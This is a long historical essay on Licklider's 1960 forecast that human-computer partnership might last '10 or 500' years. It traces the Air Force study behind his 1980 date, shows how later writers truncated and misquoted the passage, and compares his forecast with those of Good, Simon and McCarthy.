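# Licklider's 1960 forecast that human–computer partnership might last "10 or 500" years

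## What Licklider wrote in 1960 and what the numbers mean

J. C. R. Licklider (1915–1990) was an American psychologist and a founder of interactive computing, in which a person works with a computer directly and gets its answers at once. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, an eight-page article in an engineering journal, Licklider (1960) predicted that people and computers would soon form a close working partnership, and that for some years the two together would produce the most important intellectual work. He suggested that the partnership might take five years to develop and that people might then have 15 years to use it before machines could do much of the thinking by themselves, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

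Licklider first became known for his research on hearing. In *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Fano traces Licklider's turn to computers to the early 1950s, when he worked on air defense at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and saw operators point light guns at radar data on a computer's screen. In 1957 he moved to Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a small acoustics consulting firm that agreed to buy him a computer. He was still there when he wrote the article. In October 1962 he became the first director of the Pentagon's Information Processing Techniques Office, where he had the money to start the research he had outlined.

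The journal received Licklider's manuscript on 13 January 1960 and a revision five days later, so his count of years starts in January 1960. Air Force research money funded most of the background work.

### The partnership he had in mind

In biology, symbiosis is a close union between two unlike organisms. Licklider's example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, which would starve without the tree because its larva lives and feeds inside the fig. Licklider used "man-computer symbiosis" to mean a working partnership about that close, and he said plainly that none existed in 1960.

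Two other arrangements existed, and Licklider wanted neither. In the first, which J. D. North of Boulton Paul Aircraft had called "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the direction and the machine only extends the person's reach or sight. In the second, engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and leave people to do the jobs the machine can't. Licklider's example of the second was SAGE, the computer-based network that guarded the United States against bombers. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) quotes a 1958 report in which he told the Air Force that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine".

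In the partnership he proposed, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle situations that no programmer foresaw. The computer turns a hypothesis into a model and tests it against data. It searches, calculates, plots graphs and runs simulations. It may also attempt diagnosis and pattern recognition, though Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in those areas.

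Computers of the time could not work like this, because someone had to think a problem through completely before the machine could start on it. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle that way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. It prints 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, which suggest only that some tactic should be simulated, and by then the battle is long over. A faster exchange would help in such emergencies, and also with the many problems that are hard to formulate until one has tried a few things and seen what happens.

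Cost was an obstacle because a large computer was far too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Licklider's remedy was time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once by dividing its time among them. He also asked for larger memories and better ways of finding things in them, languages in which a person could state a goal instead of spelling out every step, and a display on which person and computer could both draw. Engineers had begun on some of this, but nobody had written the programs. Licklider allowed five years for all of this development and gave no argument that five years would be enough.

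### The record of his own working hours

Licklider's evidence that such a partnership would think better than a person alone was a record of how he spent his own time. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific work, like the minute-by-minute logs factory engineers kept of manual labor, and found none. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log the hours he regarded as work.

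Licklider reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the relationship at a glance. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He needed several hours of calculation to make the results comparable and a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know from them. He also found that he was choosing which questions to pursue largely by how much clerical labor they required.

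If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, the same thinking would have taken 15 per cent of the hours, making the work nearly seven times as fast. Licklider did not do this calculation, and its result is an upper limit. Someone must still tell the machine what to prepare, and Licklider knew that nobody could predict the order of the clerical steps.

The data are thin, since the only subject was Licklider himself, who was already interested in computers. Fano calls the exercise detailed and lengthy, but Licklider was more modest about it. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, joked that his main activity turned out to be keeping records, and dropped the detailed plan for that reason. He still believed the result. In an oral history recorded near the end of his life (Aspray and Norberg, 1988, *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*), he said that the article really came from those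 measurements. He also described a student's experiments, which made no sense until the two of them laid a hundred or so sheets of graph paper on the floor of an MIT building and saw an obvious pattern from a mezzanine. The story illustrates what he meant, and the figure of 85 per cent is also best read as an illustration.

### The forecast, sentence by sentence

The numbers come early in the article, in a paragraph about how long man-computer symbiosis would last. Licklider first concedes that symbiosis is probably not the final form of complex technical systems, because it is "entirely possible" that machines will in time outdo the human brain at most of what people in 1960 thought of as their own.

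He then points to signs of progress. Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 computer proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. Licklider cites a dozen papers on other programs that could rival people in a narrow field, such as chess or pattern recognition. He thinks the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had designed to handle many kinds of problem with one method, might ease some of those limits.

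To avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", Licklider then grants machines alone "dominance in the distant future of cerebration", an old word for thinking. It is hard to tell how much of this he believed, since he could have granted the point just to avoid the argument. But the bracketed "(other)" reads most naturally as Licklider counting himself among the enthusiasts. Kita reads it as meaning enthusiasts other than the researchers Licklider had just cited, and sees the whole passage as an attempt to keep Licklider's own program distinct from artificial intelligence. He could have been an enthusiast and still wanted that distinction, since he liked the field and was competing with it for the Air Force's attention.

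In *J. C. R. Icarus*, a short essay on this paragraph, Campbell finds the concession careless. The rest of Licklider's article depends on a distinction between solving a problem that someone has already formulated, which computers do well, and the "formulative" thinking that finds the problem, which Licklider leaves to people. If machines will one day dominate all thinking, they must learn to formulate problems, and he never explains how. He comes closest when he says that computers will eventually devise their own procedures for reaching "stated goals", but someone still has to state those goals. Licklider did not claim, however, that people would always keep the lead. He gives them the job of setting goals and supplying motivation "at least in the early years", so the division of labor is a stage, as the concession implies.

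Licklider presents machine dominance only as a possibility, but in the next sentence he states without hedging that there "will nevertheless be a fairly long interim" in which the main intellectual advances come from people and computers working closely together. This interim is the main part of his forecast.

Licklider then gives a date, which he takes from a study group on the Air Force's future research. The group had estimated that it would be 1980 before artificial intelligence let machines alone "do much thinking or problem solving of military significance". Licklider neither defends nor disputes this estimate, but uses it to calculate that there would be "say, five years" to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. In the last sentence he gives up most of that precision, writing that "The 15 may be 10 or 500". Whatever their number, he expected those years to be "intellectually the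 most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

### The arithmetic

Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, which would end it in 1980 (1960 + 5 + 15). If the 15 years become 10, the partnership ends in 1975, and if they become 500, it ends in 2465.

These end dates assume that development still takes five years. If it took ten, ten years of use would end in 1980, the study group's date. Changing the development time cannot explain the 500, which requires thinking machines to arrive centuries later than the study group supposed. The alternatives are also far from symmetrical, since 10 is only five years less than the original 15 and 500 is 485 more. If Licklider was correcting the study group at all, he was mostly allowing for the possibility that its date was much too early.

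The common shorthand "10 or 500 years" obscures what the numbers measure, which is how long people would use the partnership once it existed, not the time from 1960. The numbers don't directly estimate when artificial intelligence will arrive, although a reader can work out such an estimate by adding the five years of development. Licklider wrote "10 or 500", not "10 to 500", and attached no probability to either figure or to anything between them. The only figure that could serve as his best guess is 15 years, which he got by subtraction from someone else's date.

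His timetable was also imprecise at the short end. Elsewhere in the article, he envisioned a "thinking center" in 10 or 15 years, a time-shared library and computing service that would bring the partnership to many users. If the partnership lasted only 10 years, such centers would open five years before it ended or just as it was ending.

### Two different finishing lines

The subtraction is flawed because it treats 1980 as the end of the partnership, and this matters more than the size of the range. The study group's condition was that machines alone could do much thinking of military significance, which is much weaker than machine dominance, in which machines alone lead in thinking generally.

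If a computer could have planned the air defense of a continent without help in 1980, the study group's condition would have been well on the way to being met. But the interim, as Licklider defined it, would have continued if physicists and economists were still doing their best work with computers. Licklider also placed the dominance of machines in "the distant future", a phrase that doesn't fit a date only 20 years away.

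Licklider counted the years of use from 1965 to the year in which machines alone would do much militarily significant thinking, which gives 15 years if that year is 1980. But he defined the interim as lasting until machines dominate thinking as a whole, and he had no date for that. Machines can hardly reach the second stage before the first, so the partnership would last at least 15 years if the study group was right and development went to plan. It could last far longer without anyone having made a mistake.

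*Paradigm shift from Human Computer Interaction to Integration* (2017), a proposal for a conference discussion, credits Licklider with forecasting three separate phases: interaction, symbiosis and then "ultra-intelligent machines". The order represents his view fairly, though the last label is not his. His one paragraph on the subject combines the end of the second phase with an early sign of the third.

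### A range or a shrug

Some readers treat "10 or 500" as a real range. Kita reads the 500 as an admission that usable artificial intelligence might take that long. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, a history of the two fields, calls the spread "breathtaking uncertainty" and describes Licklider as a psychologist who was not convinced by the grand vision of artificial intelligence. This reading fits Licklider's prediction of a "fairly long" interim, since ten years would barely count as fairly long.

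The line may also be a dry way of saying that nobody knew. Karpathy (2023), an artificial intelligence researcher, jokes in *Licklider 1960*, a set of notes on the article, that "20 years away" is a codeword for having no idea. The joke is about the study group's date, but it also fits Licklider's reply to that date. Nothing in the article supports 500 in particular, and Licklider would probably have said where the number came from if he had meant it as a serious upper limit. Kita found that he had given the Air Force a serious estimate in the 1958 report, which said machines would need 10 to 20 years to reach the same military threshold. He also writes playfully elsewhere in the article, describing driving to Los Angeles as reducing one's distance from the smog.

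The wry reading seems better, mainly because Licklider goes straight on to say how good those years would be, and the argument for building the partnership holds whether they number 10 or 500. Even so, a joke of this kind only works if the writer thinks the long wait is possible. The choice of reading matters most for judging the forecast's accuracy. A literal range would be nearly impossible to get wrong, since a partnership that ended in 1975, 2030 or 2465 would fit it equally well. With the wry reading, only the "fairly long interim" can be checked against events.

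## The Air Force study behind the 1980 date

Licklider gave full references in 1960 for the artificial intelligence programs he mentioned, but none for the "multidisciplinary study group" behind the 1980 estimate. The historian Chigusa Kita found the likely source among Licklider's papers at MIT, a report he gave to the Air Force in November 1958 on behalf of one of the study's committees. If so, he was citing a group he had worked in.

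### The summer studies at Woods Hole

The committee was part of a large forecasting exercise, which Gorn (1988) describes in *Harnessing the Genie*, a history written for the Air Force. In 1955 General Thomas Power, who ran the service's research arm, the Air Research and Development Command (ARDC), set up six panels to forecast the future of aircraft, missiles, electronics and other fields. Their conclusions differed so widely that he looked for outside scientists to reconcile them. The National Academy of Sciences (NAS) took the job, under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman, who had directed an influential forecast for the Army Air Forces in 1945. The resulting NAS-ARDC study eventually cost $825,000.

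More than 300 people contributed over the summers of 1957 and 1958, about two-thirds of them in person at Woods Hole, on the Massachusetts coast. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the Air Force scrapped the first summer's report and asked for another that took account of space, so most of that summer's work was wasted. The second summer's schedule was tight, with rough drafts due by mid-August and the final text due at the printer by 15 November. The contract called for a report on the years 1958 to 1978.

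That report had little influence. Von Karman insisted on covering every branch of air power although the command wanted a study of space, and many senior generals disliked what the scientists wrote about limited war. Naming the study in 1960 would have made the 1980 date little more authoritative.

Gorn summarizes the findings on aircraft and missiles, propulsion, electronics, materials and weapons. His chapter on the study does not mention Licklider, thinking machines or a committee on the roles of men. The closest matches are a 1957 panel on psychological and social sciences and a life sciences committee, which Clifford Morgan chaired in 1958. Licklider's committee may have belonged to one of these, but Gorn's account is not enough to confirm this. Machine intelligence was at most a small topic in a study mainly about flight and weapons.

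### What Licklider wrote for the study

Kita describes two papers that Licklider prepared for the study. The first, "The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking", is a manuscript dated 20 August 1957, two days before one of the main meetings of the first summer.

The title is a pun on SAGE, the air defense network, which gathered radar reports by telephone line and combined them on a computer into one picture of the sky. According to the biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*, Licklider was the only psychologist in Project Charles, the MIT study of air defense that led to SAGE. Rheingold (1985) says that each SAGE computer weighed 300 tons and that the Air Force eventually bought 56 of them.

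Licklider wanted to give scientists and engineers the same kind of network. Each of his "information centers" would have a large computer that several people used at once, and telecommunication lines would connect centers in related fields. Users would type, draw curves, write on a projected display with a stylus, or speak into a microphone. SAGE consoles already offered versions of everything except speech, which was well beyond the technology of the 1950s. The larger change was that each user would work on a different problem, whereas SAGE had a single air defense procedure. Licklider also planned for a staff of "impedance matchers" to help the scientists operate the equipment.

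The manuscript's section on artificial intelligence is favorable to the field. Licklider saw little reason to limit either the person or the machine to the tasks that seemed naturally theirs. He thought a machine built partly "in man's image" would be easier to work with, so at this stage he wanted research on artificial intelligence as a way to improve the partnership.

The second paper is the text of an oral report, dated 20–21 November 1958, that Licklider gave for the Committee on the Roles of Men in Future Air Force Systems. The committee had covered more topics than he had time for, so he reported on only one, which he said its members had been calling man-computer symbiosis. This seems to be his first paper to use the term.

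Licklider opened with a joke in which the President presses a golden button, wheels whir, lights flash, and the computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. He then told the Air Force not to expect anything like that soon in intelligence work, mission planning or the control of battles. He used SAGE as a cautionary example, as he would again in 1960. He did not object to automating routine steps, and part of his complaint about men aiding the machine was that SAGE had automated less than its designers promised. But he thought a system that used people to fill gaps did not show what a real partnership could do.

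According to Kita, Licklider estimated in the same report that the Air Force would have to wait 10 to 20 years for machines that could do the thinking themselves.

### How firmly the two texts match

The main evidence linking this estimate to the one in the 1960 article is shared wording. In 1958 Licklider wrote of developments that would allow "machines alone to do much thinking or problem solving of military significance", and the same words appear in his article. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* quotes the report, and the quoted passage shares 20 consecutive words with the article, far too many for coincidence. The entry also notes that Licklider reused other parts of the report in the article. Kita treats the two estimates as the same.

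The study's official name supports the match. According to Gorn, the full name describes a "Study Group" concerned with "Long-Range Scientific and Technical Trends" that mattered to the Air Force. In 1960, Licklider described a multidisciplinary study group examining future research and development problems of the Air Force, which reads like a paraphrase of that name.

The identification is therefore strong, although Licklider never confirmed it in print. It is less clear whether he meant the whole study or only his committee by "study group". His description fits the whole study better, but the only known text containing the estimate comes from the committee. There is no sign that the hundreds of other scientists at Woods Hole considered such an estimate.

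Licklider had spoken for the committee, had chosen symbiosis as the subject of its oral report, and very probably wrote the sentence himself, though a reader in 1960 would naturally have taken the study group for an independent authority. He could fairly call the estimate the group's, since he had presented it in the group's name. But his article and the study cannot count as two separate opinions about when machines would think.

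Nobody has established who first proposed the figure, how the committee reached it, or whether anyone objected. The others may have accepted Licklider's suggestion, or he may have been reporting a view he only partly shared. The best place to look would be the committee's written report, which Licklider mentioned in his talk. Kita refers to it only through that mention and does not list the committee's members. The contract allowed the study's reports to be classified as high as Secret, which might also explain why Licklider gave no reference in a public journal.

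The date has no method behind it, so it deserves little weight as a technical forecast. Other long-range guesses from Woods Hole were also unreliable. A panel on space listed crewed flight to the moon among the prospects for the 1970s and beyond, but astronauts landed there in July 1969.

### Ten to 20 years, or 1980

The two texts give different dates. Ten to 20 years from November 1958 is 1968 to 1978, and the article's date of 1980 is two years past the end of that range. The article also replaces the range with a single year, which leaves out the earlier dates.

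If Licklider had applied the same five years of development to the 1958 range, people would have had three to 13 years to use the partnership, instead of 15. A reader of the article would not learn that the range given to the Air Force began at 1968.

The later date helped Licklider's argument, but the surviving evidence doesn't explain why he used it. The committee's written report may have given 1980, or he may have changed his mind. Kita paraphrases the figure of 10 to 20 years and quotes only the words around it, while *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* says just "many years". The exact wording of the estimate might remove some of the discrepancy.

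The range also fits the commission suspiciously well. Power first asked the Academy for an evaluation covering the next 10 to 25 years, and the 1958 contract set the period at 20. An estimate of 10 to 20 years put thinking machines within the period the committee had to discuss, but too far off for the Air Force to plan on having them. The committee may have based the estimate on its study of the programs of the day. It may also have been using the terms of its assignment to say that such machines were a long-range prospect.

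### What the date was for

The Air Force's funding for the 1960 article came from the Air Research and Development Command, which had also commissioned the study. The obvious alternative to Licklider's partnership was to aim for full automation and take people out of the system. If machines could soon plan missions alone, spending five years on a partnership first made little sense. But if such machines were 20 years away, the Air Force would have people in its systems until then and would do well to equip them properly. Licklider used the estimate this way in the 1958 report to argue for research on communication between people and machines.

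Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, later made the opposing argument. In 1965 he imagined a laboratory in which a mathematician and a computer proved theorems together, and said it would become useless once a machine could prove new theorems by itself. He also thought such machines were far off, so he and Licklider disagreed less about the date than about what to build in the meantime.

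In April 1961 Licklider drafted a report called "The Cerebral Frontier" for a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board. It came from a committee on artificial intelligence, bionics (engineering modeled on living things) and man-computer symbiosis, three approaches that were by then openly competing for money to improve the same military systems. Licklider presented symbiosis as the most practical of them, but he admitted that the programs overlapped. He recommended funding both symbiosis and artificial intelligence, partly because able young researchers were eager to start. Kita takes these researchers to be Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and others who had worked with Licklider at Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

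The recommendation counts against the most cynical reading, in which Licklider predicted a later date for thinking machines to keep funding from a competitor. He did have an interest in the outcome, since the money would go to people he knew. In the interview with Aspray and Norberg, he recalled bringing in Minsky and McCarthy as consultants, and said that his own support at the firm came largely from the Air Force and a library foundation. But his ties to these researchers were older than any contest over funding. Minsky had attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard in the 1940s, built electronic devices with him to test theories of learning, and later named him as a mentor. In the early 1950s, Licklider made a machine that could pick out one spoken word in any sentence, whoever said it.

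There is also good evidence that Licklider wanted the partnership for its own sake. Rheingold traces his interest to a model of how the brain perceives pitch, which had grown too complex to work out by hand or on the analog computers he had. Licklider finished "The Truly SAGE System" the same summer he logged his working hours, more than a year before the oral report. Like Licklider, the Institute for Defense Analyses doubted that full automation was close. Its November 1961 study for the Pentagon set an automated command system as the eventual goal but found that people commonly overrated what computers could already do. It concluded that a commander's staff would have to do most of the information processing for the time being.

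Licklider later told Aspray and Norberg that the article came from measurements he had made on himself rather than from any particular research, and he did not mention the Air Force study. That is probably an honest account of why he believed in the partnership. But it omits where he had first made the case and who was paying, which are the most likely reasons that an article about working with computers contains a date for machines that could do military thinking without people.

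## How the passage has been quoted and read since

Writers who quote Licklider's forecast usually shorten it in a way that changes what he seems to have predicted. They tend to start after he concedes that machines may one day dominate thinking, or to stop before he gives any numbers.

### Cuts, credits and dates

The complete paragraph is easy to find. MIT hosts Licklider's article online, and Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990) reprinted it six weeks after his death. *Dead Media Beat* (2012), an annotated reprint, also keeps his wording, though the annotator inserts a comment after "1980" that it was a "long grim time".

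Today in Science History's *J.C.R. Licklider Quotes*, a web page with six quotations, cites the journal, month, volume and page numbers correctly. Its quotation of the forecast starts with the study group, but an ellipsis replaces the ten words that connect the group with the Air Force. Without those words, the group could be any panel of scholars, and the phrase "military significance" later in the sentence is unexplained.

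The quotation's starting point misleads readers more than the ellipsis does. In the two sentences before the quoted text, Licklider concedes the distant future to machines and predicts a "fairly long interim" of partnership. Without those sentences, the only endpoint mentioned is the day machines can do much military thinking alone, and a reader will naturally take that for the end of the partnership. Licklider's own text is imprecise about this, but it does at least mention the later and larger change.

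The same web page quotes another of his forecasts less accurately. In the article, Licklider envisions a "thinking center" in 10 or 15 years, then says in a separate sentence that the picture "readily enlarges itself" into a network of such centers. The web page joins the two sentences with an ellipsis, so the network also seems to be due in 10 or 15 years, although Licklider gave no separate date for it.

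AZ Quotes has the same shortened forecast, with the ellipsis in the same place, but credits it to Licklider and Robert W. Taylor in 1990. The credit comes from the memorial reprint, which contains two papers. Taylor wrote its preface and directed the Digital laboratory that published it, but he co-wrote only the second paper, "The Computer as a Communication Device", from 1968. Somebody evidently attached the volume's names and date to a passage Licklider had written alone. The 1990 date makes little sense for a passage that allows five years to develop something before 1980. The reprint has no ellipsis, so the shortened wording must have come from somewhere else.

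An online encyclopedia entry on the article gives another wrong date, 8 August 1962, although a copy of the entry from March 2026 has the correct year. Licklider and Welden Clark published a paper on online communication between people and computers in 1962, which may explain the confusion. The 1962 date doesn't fit the forecast, because the 20 years it counts to 1980 would instead end in 1982.

History News Network's *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is an extract from an article in *War on the Rocks*. The article distinguishes machines that imitate human work from machines that work closely with people, and finds both ideas in the US Defense Department's strategy for artificial intelligence. It presents Licklider as perhaps the most prominent early advocate of the second. The extract makes the opposite cut, quoting his concession and the "fairly long interim" but none of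 his numbers before it turns to SAGE. The omission is strange in an article on military artificial intelligence, since the estimate Licklider cited was military. Still, this is the most faithful of the short versions, because it keeps the part of the forecast that Licklider made in his own name.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes the article at greater length but omits a longer stretch. He gives most of its opening summary, in which people set the goals and computers do the routine work, then skips with an ellipsis to the study group's estimate. The quotation keeps the reference to the Air Force but leaves out Licklider's concession that machines would eventually dominate thinking and his prediction of a fairly long interim in which people and computers would work together.

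| Version | What it keeps | What it leaves out | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today in Science History | The 1980 estimate and all the figures | The concession, the interim and the Air Force | The partnership seems to end once machines can do military thinking |
| AZ Quotes | The same text | The same words, and the true author and date | Two people seem to be forecasting 1980 from 1990 |
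| Muehlhauser | The article's summary, the Air Force estimate and all the figures | The concession and the interim | Licklider's agreement with the enthusiasts disappears |
| History News Network | The concession and the interim | Every date and figure | The order of events survives without a timetable |
| Kita | The concession, the interim and, in paraphrase, the 500 | The 10 | The 500 years become the time artificial intelligence needs |

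### How cautious was he?

Muehlhauser studied old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether past hype about artificial intelligence was a reason to distrust current predictions. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers commonly exaggerate it. He cites Licklider's passage as a reminder that some people at the time were more cautious than the famous examples suggest.

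The full paragraph only partly supports Muehlhauser. Licklider was cautious about when machines would dominate, but he thought it "entirely possible" that they would outdo the human brain at most things, which is not a conservative view of where the technology was going. The shortened quotation omits this view. It also omits the phrases "distant future" and "fairly long interim", which are good evidence for Muehlhauser because they are more cautious than anything in the sentence about 1980. A date 20 years away was not especially conservative, and Licklider had attributed it to somebody else. The caution in the shortened quotation comes mostly from the figure of 500 years and from the limited condition that machines do "much" thinking of one kind.

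Grudin's phrase "breathtaking uncertainty" also depends on the 500. His history contrasts artificial intelligence, which had a very ambitious long-term vision and needed expensive systems, with human–computer interaction, which worked on improving widely used hardware within a few years. Grudin argues that people seldom expected the vision for artificial intelligence to take as long as it did. Licklider is a useful exception in that history because in 1960 he allowed for a wait of centuries. But he also allowed for a wait of only 10 years, which a committed skeptic would have had no reason to do.

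In later work Grudin seems to have shifted his focus from how long the partnership would last to when it began. According to *Cultures and Bridges and A New Era (7 of 7)*, a set of reader's notes on one of his chapters, Grudin argues that human–computer interaction has now entered Licklider's "Phase 2", in which technology acts as a partly independent partner instead of a passive tool. Licklider did not number any phases. If symbiosis is only now beginning, the development for which he allowed five years took more than half a century, and the "10 or 500" years of use have barely started. A reader who thinks symbiosis arrived with the first interactive computers would count those years from the 1960s.

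Kita writes that Licklider mentioned that "applicable" artificial intelligence might take far longer than the 10 to 20 years of his 1958 report, perhaps 500. Her inference is reasonable, but it turns the length of the partnership into a forecast about artificial intelligence, and it leaves out the 10. Omitting that figure changes Licklider's point from an admission that the date could be wrong in either direction to an argument that the machines are probably a long way off.

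That version suits Kita's larger argument that Licklider adopted the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" to oppose full automation. The 1958 report supports that argument well enough without the 500. Kita also makes two harmless errors in quoting the concession, printing "In fact" for "In short" and "arguing" for "argument". Her bracketed gloss on "(other)" matters more, because in it she decides in passing whether Licklider counted himself among the enthusiasts.

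### Credit for the long partnership

Karpathy takes Licklider to be arguing that a period of "intelligence augmentation", in which computers extend human thinking, might be only a stage on the way to full automation but would last long enough to be worth planning for. He does not quote "10 or 500", but his summary of Licklider's paragraph is fair and keeps the point that the partnership was temporary.

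Karpathy then judges the Air Force study and Licklider separately. He writes that the study's estimate "evokes a snicker", and in December 2023 he was unsure that machines had met its condition even then, a judgment that may not have lasted. He thinks Licklider was "on the right track" in expecting augmentation to go on for a long time. But the estimate very probably came from a report that Licklider himself had given, in which case Karpathy is laughing at and praising the same man. His paraphrase is also less guarded than the original. Licklider wrote that it "would be 1980 before" machines could do such thinking, which warns readers not to expect it sooner, whereas Karpathy has the study predicting that machines would do it in 20 years.

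Karpathy's explanation for the long wait is more useful than his verdict. The programs that impressed Licklider in 1960 relied on logical rules written by hand, and Karpathy regards them as false starts. The large language models he considers most promising needed far more computing power than was available then, and trillions of words of digitized text that did not yet exist. Licklider could not have known any of this. He may deserve credit for allowing that the wait could be long, but his article doesn't mention any of the obstacles Karpathy thinks caused the delay.

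### Popular versions

Oscar Schwartz wrote about Licklider in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 8 April 2019, as part of a series called "Untold History of AI". Putra (2019) drew attention to the article and its headline about a "DARPA Dreamer" with cyborg ambitions in *J.R.C. Licklider*, a post to a mailing list on internet history. Both labels are a little off. Licklider joined the Pentagon agency now called DARPA more than two years after writing "Man-Computer Symbiosis", and "cyborg" usually means a single being that is part human and part machine. Licklider wanted a very tight coupling, but his model was the fig tree and its insect, which remain two organisms. In a follow-up post, Putra pointed out that Schwartz's article links to the full text of Licklider's paper at MIT, which includes the forecast.

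Bach (2026) opens *The Missing Half of the AI Revolution*, an article for the magazine *SUCCESS*, with Licklider, and summarizes him as arguing that the future of computing lay in systems other than machines that replace human intelligence. This is a good description of what Licklider wanted people to build in 1960, but it is wrong about the longer future, because he thought machines might well take over most human intellectual functions in time and was willing to concede that they would.

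The *You On AI Encyclopedia*, an online guide, errs in the other direction. Its entry says Licklider openly predicted that machines would come to dominate thinking, which makes the partnership "a window, not a permanent arrangement". The entry is right that the partnership was meant to be temporary, and Bach's readers would benefit from knowing this. But "predicted" is too strong for a point Licklider granted to avoid an argument.

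### McCarthy's "five to 500 years"

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, later made a similar remark that can easily be confused with Licklider's. Muehlhauser traced it to a 1977 article, in which McCarthy said that progress would require conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would need 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and he believed it would take "five to 500 years". An article the next year reported that he gave the same range for domestic robots.

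By 1981 the range had changed slightly. Marvin Minsky, an early colleague of McCarthy's in the field, told a journalist that McCarthy had once given a reporter a figure of "four to 400 years" for a truly intelligent machine. Minsky repeated this version in an interview published in 1997, when he disowned a 1970 quotation in *Life* magazine that had him expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. He said that the quotation was made up and that he had shared McCarthy's "realism". Muehlhauser could not find McCarthy's line in print before 1977, so Minsky may have been reading a later joke back into his earlier opinions.

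McCarthy was estimating the wait for artificial intelligence or robots, while Licklider was estimating how long the partnership would last. McCarthy also gave a range instead of two alternatives, and he made it wide because nobody can schedule a conceptual breakthrough.

There is no good reason to credit either man with the other's version of the joke. McCarthy could have picked it up from Licklider, since they worked together at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and Kita notes that McCarthy's 1961 lecture on time-sharing mentioned "Man-Computer Symbiosis" as a recent paper. But the two lines appeared in print 17 years apart, and two people could easily think of a range with a silly upper end independently.

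### The shortest fair quotation

Quoted alone, "10 or 500" doesn't show what would last that long, so it gets misread as a forecast of when artificial intelligence will arrive. Including the end of the previous sentence fixes this, provided the writer also explains where the 15 came from. A minimal version might read: Using an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much militarily important thinking until 1980, Licklider set aside five years for building the partnership, followed by "15 years to use it. The 15 may be 10 or 500". If there is room, the writer should also include the "fairly long interim", which Licklider predicted independently of the study group.

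## How the forecast compares with others of its time and with events

The 1980 estimate was ordinary for its time. In December 1958, less than a month after Licklider's oral report to the Air Force, the British mathematician I. J. Good lectured at IBM on machine intelligence. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. Herbert Simon, who had helped design the General Problem Solver, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do any work a person could. Muehlhauser quotes this forecast and two later ones by Good.

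| Forecaster | Made in | What machines would do | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, for the Air Force | November 1958 | Much thinking of military significance | 1968 to 1978 |
| Good | December 1958 | Serve as a really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1988 |
| Licklider, citing the study group | January 1960 | Much thinking of military significance | 1980 |
| Simon | 1960 | Any work a person can do | By 1980 |
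| Good | 1962 | Tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| Good | 1970 | Far surpass any person at all intellectual work | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The study group's condition was the easiest to meet, since it required only "much" thinking of one kind. Simon's forecast sounds the boldest, but Muehlhauser points out that he also listed the work people would keep, including jobs on rough ground, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. Simon relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a task should go to whoever is relatively better at it. People can then keep a job that machines do better, if the machines are worth even more elsewhere. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that this part of Simon's article held up remarkably well. By Simon's reasoning, people and machines would still share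 work after 1980 even if his date was right.

Unlike Licklider, Good thought that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was nearly good enough to design a better one, which would set off an "explosion" of improvement. He therefore expected the transition before machines took over to be very short. He wanted more research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Licklider correctly expected computers to be useful long before they could think alone.

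Licklider's 500 years was much more unusual than his 10. None of the other forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes from the 1950s and 1960s mentions a wait of centuries. Good came closest, because his range applied only if someone built the brain within 100 years. He thought that was "odds on", so he gave less than even odds to a longer wait. Good expressed the same doubt more usefully, because he stated his confidence and his longest time was only 2.25 times his shortest. Licklider gave no odds, and his 500 is 50 times his 10.

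### The habit of saying 20 years

Later forecasters often chose a time span similar to the study group's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level artificial intelligence and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far away for a wrong prediction to cause embarrassment soon.

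The paper also reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that somebody had mistaken a spreadsheet column for a record of who was an expert, when it recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. The predicted dates still clustered after the correction. In Armstrong's recount, 36 per cent of all the predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, as were 27 per cent of those by artificial intelligence researchers.

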